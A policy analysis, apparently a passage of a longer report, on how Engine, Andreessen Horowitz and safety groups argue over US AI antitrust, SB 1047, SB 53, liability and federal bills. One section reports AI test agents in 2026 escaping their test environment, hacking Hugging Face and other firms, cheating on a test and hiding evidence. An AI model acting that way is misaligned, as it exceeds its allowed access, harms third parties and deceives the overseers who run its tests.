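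The spending brought mixed results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which favours tighter rules, had spent $21.3 million between them on one New York primary, and that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculated that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million, and that most of what they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. The AI groups' largest general election bet lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

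Engine and Andreessen Horowitz don't appear to have signed a letter or brief together or run a joint campaign. The closest reported link is a claim that the firm has donated to Engine. Even if it has, a donation isn't necessary to explain their agreement on AI, because Engine was making the patchwork argument about privacy law before the firm announced its Little Tech agenda.

### Antitrust and the largest platforms

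Antitrust is a harder test of whom each group represents, because a rule that restrains a dominant company may help the startups competing with it. Two bills raised this issue in 2026.

California's AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, would extend the state's 1907 antitrust law from agreements between firms to single companies that monopolise a market. Engine wrote to the legislature in spring 2026 that the bill's "expansive scope, legal uncertainty, and potential for abuse" would make startups less competitive. Other groups for small technology companies, led by the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), made a similar case without Engine. ACT (2026) argued that the bill would burden its members even though they were challengers rather than dominant firms. NetChoice opposed the bill separately, objecting that California would abandon established federal standards.

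Small Business Majority (2026) supported the bill, arguing that one dominant company can cut smaller rivals off from customers and that the bill would make it easier for a small business to sue and win. A startup with no market power is an unlikely target for a monopoly case, so Engine's objection depends on the law being broad or vague enough to cover ordinary conduct, or on lawsuits that a startup can't afford to defend even if it would win.

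In August the state Senate removed private parties' right to sue under the new provision, leaving enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026). The change probably addressed part of Engine's concern about abuse, but Small Business Majority had wanted private parties to be able to sue. The legislature passed the amended bill on August 30, and Governor Newsom had until the end of September to act on it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California’s Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026). Engine's letter predates the change, so it doesn't show what Engine thought of the final version.

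The federal bill is a cleaner test because the fixed-cost argument doesn't directly apply to it. Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) on June 10. It covers only platforms above set levels of revenue and users, so a startup would have nothing to comply with. The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology (2026), a digital rights group, praised the bill as a way to open platform markets to competition.

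Its opponents had to argue that startups would suffer indirectly. In the June 2026 letter that ITIF published, they pointed to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts similar limits on large platforms. They cited a survey by the Association for Competitive Technology, which also signed the letter. It estimated that small technology firms in the EU and UK each lost $109,000 to $375,000 a year from delayed access to AI models and delayed product launches. The signers also objected that the bill picks out companies by size rather than market power, though legislators also use size to exempt startups from other rules.

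Engine didn't sign that letter, and neither did Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator, a startup investor and training programme. Y Combinator has been more willing to confront the platforms. In 2025 it urged the White House to support the Digital Markets Act and told the court in the government's search case against Google that its dominance had held startups back.

Andreessen Horowitz's position is more divided. In their 2024 agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz accused incumbents of trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle", but also complained that regulators were stopping those incumbents from buying startups. The two complaints are compatible for an investor, who can profit when a startup beats a large company or when it sells to one. Engine's comments on mergers follow similar logic. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap would apply existing antitrust law to AI, but it includes no new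 limits on how platforms treat smaller rivals. Y Combinator also makes money when startups sell, so an investor's interest in acquisitions doesn't by itself determine its view of platform rules.

### The charge that Little Tech serves the firm's portfolio

David Karpf (2024), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argued in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that Andreessen Horowitz opposes Big Tech only where it competes with companies the firm has invested in, and is happy to sell those companies to Big Tech. He took the firm's position on acquisitions as evidence that "Little Tech" is a more appealing name for what venture capitalists want, such as lower taxes and weaker regulation of cryptocurrency and AI.

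In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, surveyed 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, including companion apps linked to suicide and a service that runs fake social media accounts. A survey of the worst cases can't describe the whole portfolio, but it does show that some companies the firm backed would have had something to lose from stricter rules on how people use AI, which is the kind of regulation the firm says it supports.

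The firm's main answer is that its funds last 10 to 20 years. Perault argued that it would lose money if people came to see AI products as scams or as bad for their communities, and that it therefore wants rules that work. McCune acknowledged that this can sound like "pitching my book" (promoting one's own investments), but said that the firm's interests match the country's. He said he couldn't think of any part of the portfolio that the firm wanted left unregulated.

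A long investment period is a good answer to the charge that the firm only wants a quick profit, but a weaker answer to Karpf, because an investor with a 20-year fund still gains when a product's harms fall on other people. McCune also argues that the firm's critics get money from large philanthropies and from established companies that want to keep competitors out. As with the attack on Engine in 2018, the critics' funding doesn't show whether they are right.

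Others have used the label "Little Tech" for a different programme. In the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *New VPA Policy Agenda to Empower Little Tech*, Asad Ramzanali rejected the assumption that startups do best when government does nothing. He called on federal and state governments to reduce Big Tech's dominance so that smaller companies can compete.

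## Why Engine and safety-focused groups disagree about rules for the largest models

Safety-focused groups want binding rules for the companies that train the largest AI models. Hardly any of the startups Engine speaks for train such models, so supporters of the rules tend to say that startups have nothing to fear. Engine replies that anything that makes those models scarcer or more expensive will hurt the startups that build on them. Both sides made most of their current arguments in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047.

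### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. California allows outside groups to formally sponsor bills, and Wiener's office named three sponsors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode AI. Several startups that build or use AI also supported the bill, including Notion, Imbue and Magic, so not all startups shared Engine's view.

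The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further to adapt it) also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

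The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. A developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and show it to the state attorney general on request. The developer could train and evaluate the model, but could not release it or use it for anything else if that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Developers also had to report safety incidents.

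According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an April 2024 version, the bill was meant to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. It was also meant to prevent comparably severe threats.

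Legislators softened the bill in August 2024. Developers now had to take reasonable care, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described as the default standard in common law. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Anthropic had asked for that change, which made the bill significantly weaker, according to the Brookings article.

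### Engine's objections and the supporters' replies

Engine (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 6, before those last amendments and four days after Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent him its own objections. Engine accepted his statement that the bill would then have applied only to "a very small handful" of developers.

Engine's own estimate of an average seed-stage startup's budget, $55,000 a month, supports him. At that rate, a $100 million training run would take about 150 years of spending, and even fine-tuning at the $10 million threshold would take about 15 years. A few startups raise enough money to train very large models, but for the rest Engine's case depends on indirect effects and on later changes to the law.

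Engine mainly predicted that liability would deter companies from developing models. The bill attached penalties to a developer's judgement about safety rather than to the people who misused a model. Engine thought some developers would therefore turn to other work or leave California, so startups would have fewer competing models to choose from.

Supporters answered that reasonable care doesn't require a developer to prevent every harm, and the August amendments further narrowed the risk of a lawsuit. Writing a protocol costs little compared with a $100 million training run, but the possibility of a claim for a $500 million disaster would still have been some deterrent. Engine's letter gives a reason to expect an effect on startups, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a claim was or how much of the cost would reach them.

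Engine also expected open models to become scarcer. These models matter to startups, which can fine-tune them for their own products without paying for the expensive part of training. A developer can't control how strangers use a model it has published, and might stop publishing if courts could hold it responsible for that use. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported a similar fear that companies such as Meta would close off their models.

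Wiener promised that developers of open models would not be liable after someone else had substantially fine-tuned them. The shutdown requirement would cover only the copies a developer controlled. But a user might remove an open model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then have to show that releasing the model had been reasonable. Supporters could fairly say that caution matters most in such cases, since nobody can recall an open model. Even so, this is Engine's most plausible argument, because a company that earns little from an open release has little reason to risk a very large claim.

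SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody has tested that prediction. In *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026), Engine again worried about the supply of models, this time because of federal export controls affecting Anthropic's models and possible federal restrictions on Chinese open models.

Engine argued that thresholds based on the most advanced models of 2024 would soon be out of date, because computing would get cheaper and models would improve. Officials might then lower the thresholds to cover more companies, as had happened with the federal income tax.

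The final text addresses much of this concern. The bill covered only models that exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds, so falling computing prices would have taken models out of its scope. If prices halved, a training run that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer apply to the model. Inside Global Tech explained that a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. Legislators could still have passed a new law with a lower threshold, but that is true of any exemption for small companies.

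Governor Newsom objected to the thresholds for a different reason, warning in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones (Newsom, 2024). Engine's *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches* welcomed the veto, but a law built on Newsom's objection could cover far more startups than SB 1047 would have.

Engine's own alternative has the same problem. In its 2024 letter, Engine proposed regulating "problematic outputs or high-risk applications" instead of the technology. By early 2026, in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, it was warning that state rules for high-risk uses could cost startups tens of thousands of dollars, partly because legislators defined those uses too broadly. Those rules apply directly to startups, while SB 1047 mostly did not.

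Finally, Engine called certifying a model's safety before training "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst", because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. That is a fair objection to requiring a guarantee of safety, but the final bill required a plan and a means of shutdown before training, and allowed the developer to evaluate the trained model before deciding whether to release it. The campaign for the bill added in *Setting the Record Straight* that NIST, the federal standards agency, had published detailed guidance on managing the risks of such models in July 2024, though the bill would not have made developers follow it.

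The two sides agreed on public computing. SB 1047 included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Engine praised the idea but wanted California to pursue it through SB 893, a separate bill without SB 1047's safety duties. The joint veto letter objected that amendments had cut CalCompute back to a feasibility study. After the veto, Engine asked governments to offer startups computing power and datasets through the incubators and co-working spaces that founders already use. California revived the plan for CalCompute in SB 53 the following year.

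### Whether the harms were "theoretical"

Three weeks after sending its own letter, Engine signed the joint letter, which NetChoice published. The joint letter went further than Engine's, calling the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". Nobody had misused a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on, to cause mass casualties. The signers also cited research concluding that language models can't learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

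In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests with reduced safeguards on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions on their own. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at least one other company. They were trying to cheat on the test and hide the evidence, as Slabe recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had missed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

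The 2026 attacks caused no mass casualties, and Slabe's account mentions no weapons or damage near $500 million. The attacks therefore don't refute the letter's narrow claim about mass-casualty events. But the signers discussed only one of the harms on the bill's list. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so the attacks resemble the autonomous crimes on that list, on a smaller scale.

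SB 1047 might well have required a developer to report the Hugging Face attack. According to National Law Review's summary, the bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the user's request" as a safety incident if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It's harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack, since a company can write a good protocol and still set up a test badly.

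The incidents are a bigger problem for the signers' proposed solution, legislation that "holds bad actors directly responsible" for misuse. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer was running its own agents, so a law aimed at misuse would have had no user to punish.

Both sides also had to decide how much evidence should come before regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Newsom vetoed the bill, as Engine and its co-signers had asked, but in his veto message he agreed with the bill's supporters that California needed safety protocols and should not wait for a major catastrophe.

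### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025. According to Center Forward (2026), the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost test. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, over 750 times the yearly budget of Engine's average seed-stage startup.

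Engine was milder about SB 53. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), it called the law a "dialed-back version of 1047" that would add cost and uncertainty to model development, but much less than SB 1047 would have.

Engine opposed New York's RAISE Act more strongly. In August 2025, it asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the version legislators had passed because that version would hold model developers liable for what their users did, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025). Hochul signed the act that December. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) describes the act's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents within 72 hours. The amended act closely follows SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

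These changes addressed part of Engine's complaint but didn't win its support. Engine wrote in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the template shared by California and New York "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else", since startups build on the models it covers. By then, Illinois had passed SB 315, which adds mandatory audits by outside firms from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. Engine had already said that audit requirements and badly designed liability rules were the most likely to affect the price and availability of models.

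Engine's patchwork argument is weaker for these laws than for others because, by its own account, the three states largely share a template and few startups have to comply with it. Most of the differences that startups face directly come from other laws. In the same article, Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which at least a dozen became law. A startup that offers a tutoring or customer service chatbot may have to follow several of these laws.

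### Who should pay when a model causes harm

Engine returned to liability in autumn 2026 in an article called *Getting liability questions right matters for startup innovation*, published during the midterm campaign, while policymakers were still proposing AI rules. Earlier that year, it had argued that making developers liable for users' actions would discourage them from building and releasing models, especially open ones. It also worried that startups selling AI tools could be sued over misuse by customers that they didn't control.

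The Future of Life Institute, a safety-focused group, thinks smaller companies are already exposed to too much liability. Its model bill for state legislators would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The institute argues that the developer is best placed to test a model and prevent foreseeable harm, but that contracts shift liability to the companies that use it. On this view, a startup sued over a defect in a model it licensed would be better off if the developer had to share the cost.

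Two details of the model bill could help or hurt startups. It allows joint and several liability, which generally means a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies at fault. That could help a startup with a rich supplier but leave another paying the share of a supplier that has collapsed. The bill also excuses the original developer if someone else has substantially altered the AI model, and some startups that fine-tune models could count as having done so.

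Safety-focused groups don't all favour the same approach to liability. Haykel (2025) compared ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation: immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information, and a compensation scheme that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. Ramakrishnan (2026) argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wanted government or neutral experts to check the developers' work beforehand.

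Engine opposes both the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before any harm occurs and developer liability for what users do afterwards. The remaining safeguards are penalties for people who misuse models and the voluntary guidance Engine recommended after the veto. These may be enough for an ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot, but they offer much less protection when a model acts without instructions or the harm is too large for the culprit to pay for.

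### Proposals in Congress

Engine and the safety-focused groups both want Congress to act, but they disagree about which state laws a federal law should replace. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined transparency duties and outside audits with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to the law firm Mintz in its *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). By August, opposition to preemption had stalled the draft, the firm reported in its *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026).

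Engine described the draft that June without endorsing or opposing it, and asked for a bipartisan framework with consistent national rules. Like Andreessen Horowitz's plan, the draft would probably have left startups with many different state rules, such as those on chatbots and high-risk uses.

The agent incidents then changed the debate. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. Twenty organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, two of SB 1047's sponsors, wrote to the Senate on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signers asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could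 exceed. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Engine's call for uniform rules, repeated in its *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026), is hard to reconcile with that last demand. As a compromise, Congress could let states go further on frontier models, which few startups train, and set one national rule for the products startups sell. Engine would still worry about the price of models, and some consumer groups would object to losing state protections.

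By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so it falls short of the minimum set out in the September letter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

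None of the headlines on Engine's news page up to mid-November mentions any of the three proposals, so its position on them is unclear. Judging by its past arguments, Engine would probably dislike required approval before release and prefer one national standard to a federal minimum. Its view of the SAFE AI Act's liability rule is harder to predict, because Engine has mainly objected to holding developers liable for what users do, and this rule concerns what a model does without anyone intending it.
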